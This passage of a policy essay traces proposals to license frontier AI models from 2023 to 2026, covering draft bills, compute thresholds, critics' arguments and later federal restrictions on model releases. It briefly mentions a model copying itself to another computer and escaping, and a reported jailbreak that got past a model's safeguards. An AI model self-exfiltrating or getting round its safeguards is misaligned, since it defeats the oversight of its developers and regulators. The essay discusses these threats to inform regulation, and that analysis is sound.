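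An AI license could work in a similar way. A developer would apply before training, and its license might require that the finished model fail to copy itself to another computer in 100 supervised attempts. Altman used the placeholders X and Y instead of naming such criteria. The method suits reactors better because engineers can predict a reactor's behavior much more reliably than developers can predict a model's abilities. Criteria that officials write before training could miss an unexpected ability.

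The commission can revoke a license for a false statement in the application, for breaking the license's terms or the commission's rules, or because of facts that would have justified refusing the license. That last ground would be useful for AI. If researchers discovered a year after a model's release that it could help someone make a pathogen, the regulator could act even though the developer had been honest and followed every rule.

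At least 180 days before a company with a combined license first loads fuel into a nuclear plant, the commission must also publish a notice, and anyone whose interests the plant may affect has 60 days to request a hearing. They must present initial evidence that the plant does not or will not meet one of the criteria, and explain the safety consequences. None of the 2023 proposals gave the public a way to challenge an individual license.

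Drug law has a decision deadline that a bill on AI could have copied. Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs*, the government has 180 days to approve an application or offer the manufacturer a hearing, unless the two sides agree on more time. A manufacturer can also meet officials beforehand to agree in writing on the design and size of its clinical trials. After testing begins, officials can change the agreement only if the manufacturer consents or the director of the reviewing division identifies a substantial scientific issue essential to judging the drug.

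Such an agreement would have suited AI in 2023, when tests for dangerous capabilities were still changing quickly. It would have stopped regulators from inventing new tests after seeing the results, and developers from choosing only tests that their models pass. Blumenthal and Hawley could have adopted this procedure without knowing which tests would prove best.

### What the model bill settled and what it left open

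The Center for AI Policy's bill would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, with a head appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reviewed the bill section by section in *RTFB* and called it "forceful, flawed and thoughtful".

The bill classifies systems by compute at first and by capability later. A system below 10²⁴ FLOP initially counts as low-concern and faces no restrictions. If a system is above that threshold but not yet in a higher tier, its developer must register the training plan and test the system every month. If the system scores 80% on any of the specified benchmarks, it becomes high-concern and the developer must stop training.

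A high-concern system needs separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the weights, and deployment. A panel of three randomly chosen judges, who are officials of the new agency, has 60 days to review each application. A developer whose application is denied can go to an appeals board and then to court.

The rules against conflicts of interest are also specific. Senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. The 2023 framework had asked only for "strong" rules. Mowshowitz worried that the drafted rules might be too strict, and they would make it harder to hire people who understand the models.

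The judges would score each application on factors such as the evidence that the system is aligned (reliably does what its developer intends), the plan for shutting it down, and the danger that it could help someone make a bioweapon. The bill sets no score that guarantees a permit. The judges could also consider the applicant's resources and reputation, which might favor established companies. Mowshowitz objected that a company could develop an expensive system without being able to predict whether it would be allowed to deploy it. Even with its 60-day panels and appeals board, the bill did not specify what result should stop a release, which Altman had also left open in May 2023.

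The agency would also have to define the most dangerous systems, called "extremely high-concern", within 12 months and write the requirements for deploying them within 30 months.

The drafted penalties contained a mistake that would not have been visible in a one-page framework. A developer that trained a system after officials rejected its application would commit a felony and risk 10 to 25 years in prison. One that used or improved a frontier model without ever applying would commit a misdemeanor, with a maximum of one year. A reckless company would therefore face a lighter penalty if it never applied. Congress could easily correct this once both clauses had been drafted.

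The bill is less decisive about models with published weights. Officials would have to weigh the benefits of open collaboration against the risk that nobody can withdraw such a model, and the bill rules out "automatic determinations" either way. Yet its scoring criteria favor developers that can trace users, prevent dangerous modifications and shut a system down. Mowshowitz concluded that an open high-concern model would fail most of the criteria and that the law should forbid it. A supporter of open models could argue instead that this conflict is a reason to rewrite the criteria.

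Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". The bill's detail made it easier to attack. Altman and the senators avoided much of that opposition by endorsing a license without describing one, and this vagueness may have helped them agree in public.

### A Senate bill with the power to refuse

Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, and four colleagues introduced a bill in December 2024 that comes closer to a license than any bill Blumenthal and Hawley have written. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), or S. 5616, would set up a review office in the Commerce Department. The bill covers models that are available to American users, took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and are either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology or cybersecurity.

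The process has several steps:

1. The office designs an evaluation for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.
2. The developer runs the evaluation, notifies the office that it wants to deploy the model, and sends in the results.
3. The office may open a review, which it must finish within 90 days.
4. If the developer has not reduced the risks sufficiently, the office may prohibit deployment. It must explain why.
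5. The developer can request another review or appeal to the secretary of commerce, each with its own 90-day limit.

Under the bill, anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill authorizes $50 million for the office and lets it hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules. It treats publishing a model's weights as deployment, so an open model would go through the same process as a closed one.

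The bill also includes part of a safety standard. Officials would first estimate how easily a person could create one of these threats without a frontier model (the "baseline risk"), and then assess how much easier the model would make it. This comparison addresses the objection to Altman's biological example that a textbook can also help a biologist. The bill does not set a limit on this extra help, so the office would have to set one in its scoring rubrics within a year.

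Under S. 5616, officials could not require tests for risks outside those five categories. Altman's best-known example, a model that copies itself and escapes, would be covered only if officials could classify it as a cyber risk, and his other example, persuasion, would not be covered. The sponsors made the bill more precise partly by leaving out the dangers that are hardest to measure.

S. 5616 still falls slightly short of a license as the term is used here. It bans the deployment of prohibited models but does not clearly require a developer to wait for the office's decision. The secretary could add that requirement through regulations on timing. Without them, a company might release its model the day after notifying the office.

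### Testing the thresholds on GPT-4

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates it at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is enough to compare how different thresholds would have applied to the model.

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, and GPT-4 used about twice that. President Biden's order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10²⁶ for most models, about five times what GPT-4 used, and at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. California's SB 1047, as the legislature passed it in 2024, also used 10²⁶ but applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would not have covered GPT-4 either.

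None of these three texts created a license. The order required reports to the government. The AI Act requires developers above its threshold to notify the European Commission, test their models and report serious incidents. SB 1047 would have made developers assess their models' risks, and an Assembly committee's version would have given oversight to a new Frontier Model Division, according to the California Assembly. An earlier draft would have let developers determine for themselves whether their models qualified for a limited exemption, according to LegiPlex's summary.

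Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems, as quoted in Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). Any compute threshold is open to this objection because it covers a large model regardless of how people use it.

Choosing between thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ would have exposed a disagreement between the 2023 proposals. The lower threshold would have required OpenAI to get a license for GPT-4, which it was already selling. The higher one would have exempted existing models, as Altman wanted, including GPT-4, the only model named in Blumenthal and Hawley's framework. The senators eventually chose 10²⁶ for their 2025 testing bill, which therefore would not cover GPT-4.

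#### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

Microsoft warned in May 2023 that compute was "unlikely to be durable" as a measure of capability, because algorithms keep improving. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated, from more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months. The 95% confidence interval was about 5 to 14 months.

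If that rate holds, the time until a capability drops below a fixed threshold is:

months = halving time × log₂(original training compute ÷ threshold)

A developer could have matched GPT-4 with less than the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP about 8.6 months after its release (8 × log₂(2.1)). The ends of the confidence interval give a range of 5 to 15 months. GPT-4 was released in March 2023, so the central estimate falls around December 2023, the month in which European negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act.

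The higher threshold becomes outdated just as quickly. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP is the first to have some dangerous ability. Another developer could reproduce that ability with 10²⁵ FLOP after 8 × log₂(10) months, a little over two years. To still cover models with that ability, the threshold in Biden's order would have had to fall to 10²⁵ FLOP by January 2026.

The largest new models would still need a license under a fixed compute threshold, since their developers use more compute each year. But later models that match earlier frontier models with less training compute could fall below it. This does no harm if the earlier models were safe. If a regulator had licensed one only on condition that its developer check customers' identities, however, a competitor could soon offer an equivalent model to anyone.

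The calculation is rough because Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, not how well they can plan a cyberattack. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also casts doubt on a smooth rate of progress. It finds much smaller efficiency gains for models trained with little compute, and it attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to one change, the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, which current language models use. A threshold might therefore work for several years and then fail after one discovery.

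A law can account for the falling amount of compute needed for a given ability if someone has the power to change the law's threshold. The European Commission can adjust the AI Act's threshold itself. Under S. 5616, the secretary of commerce would recommend changes to Congress at least every two years. If the compute needed halves every 8 months, it falls by a factor of eight in two years, before Congress begins to debate the recommendation.

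### What people had drafted by late 2023

Early policy proposals are rarely detailed, and Altman testified less than six months after ChatGPT came out. This is a good defense of his May testimony but a weaker one of the later proposals, because by September the companies and senators had more to draw on, including a paper that some of the companies' staff had helped write.

#### *Frontier AI Regulation*

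*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discussed licensing in more depth than either company had. The paper appeared in July, about two weeks after Altman's written answers. Its six lead authors included Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was among the other authors. Authorship did not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by an employer, so the paper is not company policy. But it shows that people at both companies had access to more developed ideas than their employers put forward.

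The paper argues for licensing development not only because models could be stolen before release, but also because developers often use them internally or try them out on a small scale before a public launch. A license to develop a model could therefore require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. The paper cites existing US rules of this type. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone can test it, and most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections.

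They also suggested how test results could determine what happens to a model:

- If a severe risk is extremely unlikely, the developer can release the model without extra restrictions.
- If testers find no severe risk but remain uncertain, the developer monitors the model closely, perhaps for 12 months.
- If some uses are dangerous and others are safe, the developer adds safeguards such as identity checks or bans on certain applications.
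- If nobody can reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, the developer does not release the model and considers deleting it.

The paper's example of the last case was an assistant that could design new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic and order their manufacture by itself. The paper gives no measure of "enough confidence", but the senators could have used this rule as a starting point.

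Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10²⁶ FLOP as an example threshold and estimated that a training run of that size would cost around $100 million or more in compute. They proposed that the threshold could fall automatically as algorithms improved, much as some amounts in American law rise with inflation. For openly released models, they suggested minimal requirements starting at a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold, because someone else could train a released model further and push its total compute past the threshold.

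They also examined a moving threshold like the one in Altman's June answers, set by the most capable models already known to be safe. It is hard to know which planned models will be more capable. A new model might use less compute than a safe predecessor and still surpass it because of a better algorithm or better data. The regulator would need sensitive technical information to tell a trivial change from a dangerous one. OpenAI did not address this problem in its proposals.

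#### Where the authors held back

Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to begin with safety standards and better information about what developers were doing. They considered licensing justified only for the most dangerous activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation seemed inadequate. They did not recommend it for the models of 2023, because it could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. The senators' proposal, by contrast, started with licensing and applied it to GPT-4.

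*Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety* acknowledged that its definition of frontier AI was not precise enough for regulation, and it made no "definite recommendation" for a threshold. Some of its authors would have defined frontier AI by how far a model advances the frontier instead of by dangerous capabilities. The paper took no position on which agency should be in charge. It also warned that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies, that a government could abuse its control over AI, and that companies might capture the regulator.

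Their doubts about testing were the most serious. Existing methods relied heavily on testers' judgment, and testers could not apply them consistently to different models. These problems support the companies' decision not to publish a pass mark in 2023, but do not explain why the companies offered no compute figure, decision deadline or grounds for revocation.

#### Other texts that were available

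When the senators announced their framework in September, Anthropic had given the Commerce Department a figure of 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with definitions, duties and fines. The proposal treated remote biometric identification as high-risk and required an assessment before anyone could sell such a system. It did not require a license, but the senators could have adapted its detailed legal text for their plan to license facial recognition.

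Canada's government introduced an AI bill in 2022 that left the definition of a "high-impact system" to later regulations. The senators were not unusual in postponing their hardest question, since even a formal bill had done so.

More detail became available in October 2023, too late for the framework but in time for the bill that Blumenthal hoped to have by the end of the year. Biden's order set thresholds for models and computing clusters. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) also cites a paper by Helen Toner and Tim Fist on design choices for regulating frontier AI, published on October 26, and the British government's document on emerging safety processes.

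Legislators have since tended to require developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks, rather than write a safety standard themselves. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this approach among American states. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would adopt rules from several of those states, including California's SB 53, and override state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup* (2026).

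## Why companies would ask for licenses, and what they did next

OpenAI and Microsoft could have put more detail into their 2023 licensing proposals. Perhaps they never expected to need a license, or perhaps they feared future models but had not yet done the legal work. Their papers are consistent with either explanation. A better test is to compare what a company with each motive would do next with what these two did when they faced real rules from governments in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington.

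### Four possible motives

Sam Altman may have meant what he said. A company that fears its own future models would test them before release even where no law required it, accept rules that cost it money, and ask for the same things in private as in public. It might still oppose a bill it thought badly written, so sincere fear is hard to rule out as a motive.

Another possibility is that OpenAI and Microsoft wanted to make life harder for competitors. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman wrote about this strategy in 1983 under the name "raising rivals' costs". A firm can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Licensing can work this way when much of the expense is fixed. Suppose, as an illustration, that every license holder must spend $20 million a year on testers, lawyers and secure computers:

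share of revenue = fixed cost ÷ annual revenue

A $20 million license would cost a company with revenue of $200 billion, a little less than Microsoft's in 2023, 0.01% of its revenue, and a startup with revenue of $50 million 40%. A company that wanted licensing in order to raise its competitors' costs would lobby hard for a statute, since a proposal raises nobody's costs, and would resist exemptions for the firms just behind it.

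An endorsement can also be cheap advertising. It pleases senators, reporters and nervous customers, and it costs little if the law never passes. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that licensing would cost a company $500 million in compliance and delayed sales, and that Congress has a 2% chance of enacting it:

expected cost = chance of passage × cost if passed = 0.02 × $500 million = $10 million

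Even $10 million overstates the cost of an endorsement, because Congress might pass the law without the company's help. If the endorsement raises the chance of passage from 2% to 3%, its expected cost is 0.01 × $500 million, or $5 million. Once a bill is close to passing, a lobbying campaign that cuts its chances by ten percentage points is worth $50 million to the same company. A company that wanted only goodwill would therefore praise laws in vague terms while they were far from passing and oppose the ones that were about to pass.

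In 2023, though, Altman could not be sure the chance was small. Axios (2023) reported in July that licensing was gaining support in Congress.

Finally, a company that expects to be regulated may ask early for rules it can accept. It would favor a single federal law, preferably one that overrides state laws, and resist stricter rules from states or foreign governments. The strength of its support would depend on how likely worse rules seemed.

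These motives can easily mix, and Microsoft had another. In his September testimony, Smith (2023) argued that accountability would help people use AI more widely, and that the countries that adopt a technology fastest often do better than the ones that invent it. A company that sells AI to banks and hospitals gains from rules that reassure its customers, whether or not those rules hurt a rival.

### The critics of 2023 and the companies' reply

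Many critics thought licensing would protect the leading companies, whether or not those companies intended it. According to Axios, smaller firms and researchers worried that a cumbersome system would shut out anyone without the resources to comply. OpenAI and Microsoft responded that only frontier models would need a license, so startups, academics and most open-source projects could carry on as before. That exemption would not help smaller firms that wanted to build frontier models themselves.

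#### Competition

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI startups, accused people who supported regulation of self-interest in a June essay on a16z, the firm's website. He compared their campaign to Prohibition. Devout Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they believed it caused America's moral decline, while bootleggers stood to get rich by selling it illegally (Fortune, 2023). Andreessen argued that the bootleggers win in such alliances. He cited the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which its supporters presented as a cure for banks that were "too big to fail", and noted that the same banks had since grown much larger. He feared that the big AI companies would form a cartel "insulated from market competition" (quoted in The Decoder).

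The banking example is not very strong. The largest banks may have grown for reasons other than the law, and they had already taken over several failing banks during the crisis. The AI industry also did not divide as Andreessen's theory predicts. Google and IBM could have afforded a license too, but both argued against that kind of regulation.

The charge of regulatory capture is more plausible against OpenAI alone. OpenAI led the field in 2023, so a license for models beyond GPT-4 would have hindered the companies trying to overtake it, including Google. Fortune (2023) noted that Altman had also spoken against regulatory capture, but a company that wanted it would be unlikely to say so.

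With a threshold, the startup in the earlier example would pay nothing, instead of 40% of its revenue, until it tried to reach the frontier. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost around $100 million in compute, so a $20 million license would raise the cost by a fifth. Investors who can fund such a run can probably cover the license too, but they may be less willing to fund the run at all if an official can forbid the company to sell the resulting model. OpenAI already had a popular product on the market, so it would have depended much less on a single approval.

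Brookings argued that licensing was not enough by itself, especially if it applied only above what Altman called "a certain scale of capabilities".

#### Enforcement

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in June 2023 that people with bad intentions would train models without a license. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they objected to the idea of monitoring datacenters for large training jobs because the amount of computation needed for any given ability keeps shrinking. Training an image classifier to the same performance took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012.

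Their other example was Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, which its developer trained on 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the rental prices they quoted, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, the run would have cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. They put it at less than $1 million, noting that bulk buyers generally pay less than the hourly rate.

Falcon is weak evidence about a license limited to the frontier. Even running constantly at their top speed of about 312 trillion operations a second each, the chips used to train it could have done only about 6 × 10²³ operations in 60 days. That is less than a hundredth of the 10²⁶ that Anthropic suggested the same month. OpenAI and Microsoft did not want models like Falcon to require a license.

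Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this reply. They conceded that a threshold might be more feasible, but wrote that governments would need "extraordinary powers" to enforce it unless everyone capable of training such a model chose to comply. They thought a threshold would gain a few years at most. That could still be valuable if governments used the time to prepare, for example by improving defenses against engineered pathogens. Enforcement also need not have required such extraordinary powers at first, because inspectors could have started with the few dozen datacenters large enough for a frontier training run.

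Their two main objections, that licensing would be unenforceable and that it would hurt competition, are also in tension, because a license nobody can enforce will not keep competitors out. Both could hold if honest startups obeyed the rules while criminals ignored them. But licensing would then still reduce the number of people building dangerous models, which is much of what its supporters wanted.

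According to TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also worried that stopping unlicensed developers would take "Orwellian" monitoring, and he doubted that China would follow the same rules. A high threshold partly addresses the concern about surveillance, since the government would not have to watch ordinary programmers, but it does not address the concern about China.

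Thierer preferred "soft law". R Street Institute's *How to avoid federal over-regulation of artificial intelligence* lists soft-law tools such as agency guidance, voluntary codes of conduct, insurance and private standards bodies, and contrasts them with a regulator modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or the FDA. Thierer and Microsoft both pointed to NIST's voluntary risk management framework, but they disagreed about whether the most capable models should also require a license.

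#### Open models and the concentration of power

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, made the argument that the threshold answers least well. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning group fast.ai, began it as a critical review of *Frontier AI Regulation*, the July paper by Anderljung and colleagues. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee that people will never misuse it.
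2. A regulator who demands such a guarantee will therefore let the public reach the model only through a restricted service, such as ChatGPT.
3. The company's own staff, and anyone who steals the weights, will still have the full model, which is far more powerful than the service.
4. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, these few people could dominate everyone else, including the government that is supposed to regulate them.

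Howard thinks licensing makes this worse because newcomers would need permission to build anything as good as the best existing model. The board granting it might become the most powerful group in the world and an obvious target for capture.

Howard accepted that the danger depends on how far AI advances. If progress hit a limit, he thought the worst outcome would be unnecessary rules and some capture of a fairly valuable market, which society could tolerate.

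A threshold protects open models only while they stay behind the frontier. Howard argued, much as IBM did, that an open model past that point could never offer the same guarantees as an approved closed one, even with identical data and training, because anyone could retrain it.

Whether it would be bad to keep open models away from the frontier depends on what they can do. Nobody can withdraw a published model that turns out to help people make pathogens. Howard proposed securing the targets and tools of an attack instead, including every benchtop DNA printer that could produce a dangerous pathogen. He admitted this would be a big job, but thought it much smaller and less invasive than restricting the world's computers.

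#### Capture that weakens the rules

Andreessen and Howard feared that companies would capture the regulator and then use strict rules against competitors. But when Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 paper on regulatory capture, the experts were mainly concerned that companies would bring about weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that favored some goals over others. The channel of influence that came up most often, in 15 interviews, was agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials discuss.

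Even if Altman meant every word, his testimony could have drawn attention away from the chatbots already on sale, because senators who spent the summer discussing licenses for future models had less time for current ones. But OpenAI did not control the agenda for long. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework covered GPT-4 and facial recognition, and it allowed private lawsuits.

The tests required for a license could also lead to regulatory capture. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a license that depends at least partly on required experiments, and argue that simply copying it would work badly for frontier AI. If officials have no established experiments to require, they must rely on the applicant's judgment about what is safe, which gives the applicant more influence over them.

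### From Brussels to Sacramento, 2022 to 2024

#### The European AI Act

OpenAI was already lobbying on the European Union's draft AI Act before Altman spoke to the Senate. In September 2022, it told European officials that GPT-3 was not by itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways, according to documents that TIME obtained from the European Commission and published in June 2023. The draft placed its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. The version that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, and gave their developers a shorter list of duties.

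About a week after the Senate hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave.

The lobbying came first and concerned models for which Altman never wanted to require licenses, so neither episode was a reversal. OpenAI could consistently believe that GPT-3 was fairly safe and that some later model would not be. Still, that spring it was asking for strict rules on products it did not yet have while resisting them for products it already sold.

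#### The White House commitments

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to have their own staff and outsiders test models before release, protect unreleased weights from theft, report what their models could and could not do, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Most of the promises covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and others already released. Microsoft also promised to advocate a national registry of high-risk AI systems, which would require registration rather than a license, and made some other promises of its own.

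This was close to the soft law that Thierer wanted. Google and Meta signed too, so a company's signature is weak evidence that it sincerely favored licensing.

The developers' later actions are better evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI have given the government models to test before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute. The testers now work at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. No law required the testing, which took staff time and exposed unreleased products to outsiders. A company with real safety concerns would do this. The testing also earned goodwill and let opponents of compulsory testing argue that a new law was unnecessary.

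#### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would not have required a license, but it was close to passing in August 2024, and no federal licensing bill has come close. On August 21, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, to oppose it. Kwon argued that Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier AI, and that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticize any of the bill's provisions.

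Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote publicly that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but now opposed it when "actual regulation" was under consideration.

OpenAI's preference for federal law was reasonable, since fifty sets of state rules for the same model would be wasteful and dangerous capabilities are partly a national security issue. But Congress was not close to passing a similar law, so in practice the choice in August 2024 was between California's rules and none. OpenAI did endorse a Senate bill that summer to give the federal AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of the Commerce Department's testing center, a permanent legal basis, but the institute tested models only with the developer's agreement.

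Microsoft kept a much lower profile. It belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill, but companies do not always agree with their trade groups.

Anthropic had never asked for a license, yet it was more favorable to the bill than OpenAI was. In July it asked the legislature to drop a planned state agency and limit the state's power to act before harm had occurred. After the legislature amended the bill, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs.

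### The Senate Commerce hearing of May 2025

Altman and Smith testified together before the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8, 2025. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman, asked Altman how harmful it would be for the United States to follow Europe and create a heavy-handed system of prior government approval. Altman said it would be "disastrous".

Altman's answer to Cruz was a large change from two years earlier, when he said yes to Senator Graham's question about whether tools like OpenAI's should need a license. But Cruz's question was as leading as Graham's, and Altman agreed with both senators. Cruz was also describing something stricter than European law, because the AI Act does not require a government to approve a general-purpose model before release. Someone could believe that heavy-handed approval would be disastrous and that a lighter license for a few models would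 be sensible. Altman did not make that distinction or defend the license he had proposed in 2023.

He was more forthcoming when Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said he thought some policy was good but that it could easily go too far, a fear that had grown as he learned more about how the world works. He also told the committee that he wanted a single, light-touch federal approach and could hardly imagine complying with 50 different sets of state rules. In March, OpenAI had similarly asked the White House for a voluntary partnership with the federal government and relief from burdensome state laws.

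Smith did not renew his call for a licensing agency either. He talked mainly about electricity, permits for datacenters, training workers and selling American technology abroad. He thought the winner of the race with China would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely. This continued the argument he had used in 2023 to support regulation, but in 2025 he used it to ask for fewer obstacles.

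### Permission without a licensing law, 2026

In June 2026 the federal government began to control the release of frontier models without a licensing law. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review before release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written by Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, quotes a clause stating that the order does not authorize "mandatory governmental licensing". On June 4, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* that Altman was likewise urging lawmakers to reject approvals before release and to pay for testing at the Commerce Department.

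#### Anthropic asks for a power to block, and meets one

Dario Amodei took the opposite position at about the same time. His essay "Policy on the AI Exponential", quoted in *Did Anthropic Ask for This?* (SE Gyges, 2026), called for the government to have "the power to block or deter deployment" of a model with unacceptable risks. He wanted officials to use this power in light of a third-party assessment and only for four specific risks.

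A few days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both from the market.

The government did not follow the procedure that Amodei had proposed, so SE Gyges went too far in thinking that Anthropic had directly asked for this. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the apparent cause was Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and officials did not rely on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. Transformer called the outcome "the worst version" of a licensing regime.

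*Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic said the order might rest on a misunderstanding about security flaws in Fable 5. The company had just lost its best products to a power to block unsafe models, but it still supported such a power as long as Congress created "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to a statement reprinted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

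#### OpenAI complies and objects

Two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed, but told officials this was "not our preferred long term model". According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company had expected a staggered release, but not restrictions as severe as government approval of each customer and a limit of around 20 partners.

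In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (June 26, 2026), OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and people defending computer systems. Altman's post about the limited launch began with "Bad news". But OpenAI also said it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

The restrictions ended in early July. A White House official denied to Axios that the government had cleared the model, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." That was legally correct, and OpenAI could have refused the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Analysts at think tanks with quite different politics concluded that the voluntary program worked like a license. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, called it "de facto involuntary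 licensing", and Conner agreed in his analysis for the Center for American Progress.

In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the administration still had not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. Without a statute, officials could answer such questions case by case and in private.

#### Microsoft wants rules, and OpenAI asks for mandatory ones

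Smith complained about this in July, saying that the country had "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and that businesses could not plan without rules (Nolan 2026, *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*). He thought the government had been right to act on an urgent cybersecurity risk, and that frontier models needed an assessment before release. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market and, when it refused, turned to export controls because they had no other legal tool.

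That is much closer to his September 2023 position than to his silence on licensing in May 2025. He did not explicitly ask for a license, and he warned against being "heavy-handed". He also worried that foreign customers would hesitate to buy American AI if the U.S. government could suddenly cut off the supply.

OpenAI moved back toward supporting compulsory rules over the summer. Altman told reporters on July 29 that he supported federal AI legislation (PYMNTS, *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit*, 2026). In September the company endorsed a plan to require third-party reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the company's other requests as testing protocols, incident reports and "pre-deployment evaluation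 gates".

"Gates" could mean that a company only has to complete an evaluation, as in Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 testing bill, or that an official must accept the result, as Altman proposed in May 2023.

A few days later, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) identified OpenAI as the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. According to *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026), Altman also said that OpenAI would slow its AI work without waiting for Congress, and explained that "pacing is not stopping". If OpenAI slows down while its competitors do not, that will be stronger evidence of concern than any of its statements about legislation.

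### Which motives the record fits

The wish to head off stricter or conflicting rules fits OpenAI's conduct over a longer period than the other motives do. It would explain why OpenAI lobbied in Brussels, appealed to Congress when California was about to act, and asked for one light federal approach in 2025. It would also explain why OpenAI wanted a federal statute in September 2026, after officials had shown that they could hold back a model without one. It explains the call for licensing in May 2023 less well, because no American state was then close to regulating frontier models. This explanation is also hard to test, because almost any preference for one rule over another could count as evidence for it.

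Companies may have supported licensing because it was an easy way to win goodwill. That would explain why they endorsed it vaguely in 2023 and opposed SB 1047 a year later, when a bill was close to passing. It explains OpenAI's position in September 2026 less well. OpenAI asked for mandatory rules even though the Senate majority leader was by then helping to negotiate a bill that included a power to block models, although the House was unlikely to act soon.

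OpenAI's later conduct gives little sign that it wanted a license in order to hurt competitors. A company with that aim would likely have drafted a statute and fought for it. The advantage may also have faded by 2025, because a license raises costs only for companies that have to obey it, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, which could train models beyond the reach of American law, had become serious competitors. The motive could therefore still have played some part in 2023, when OpenAI's lead was larger and its main rivals were American.

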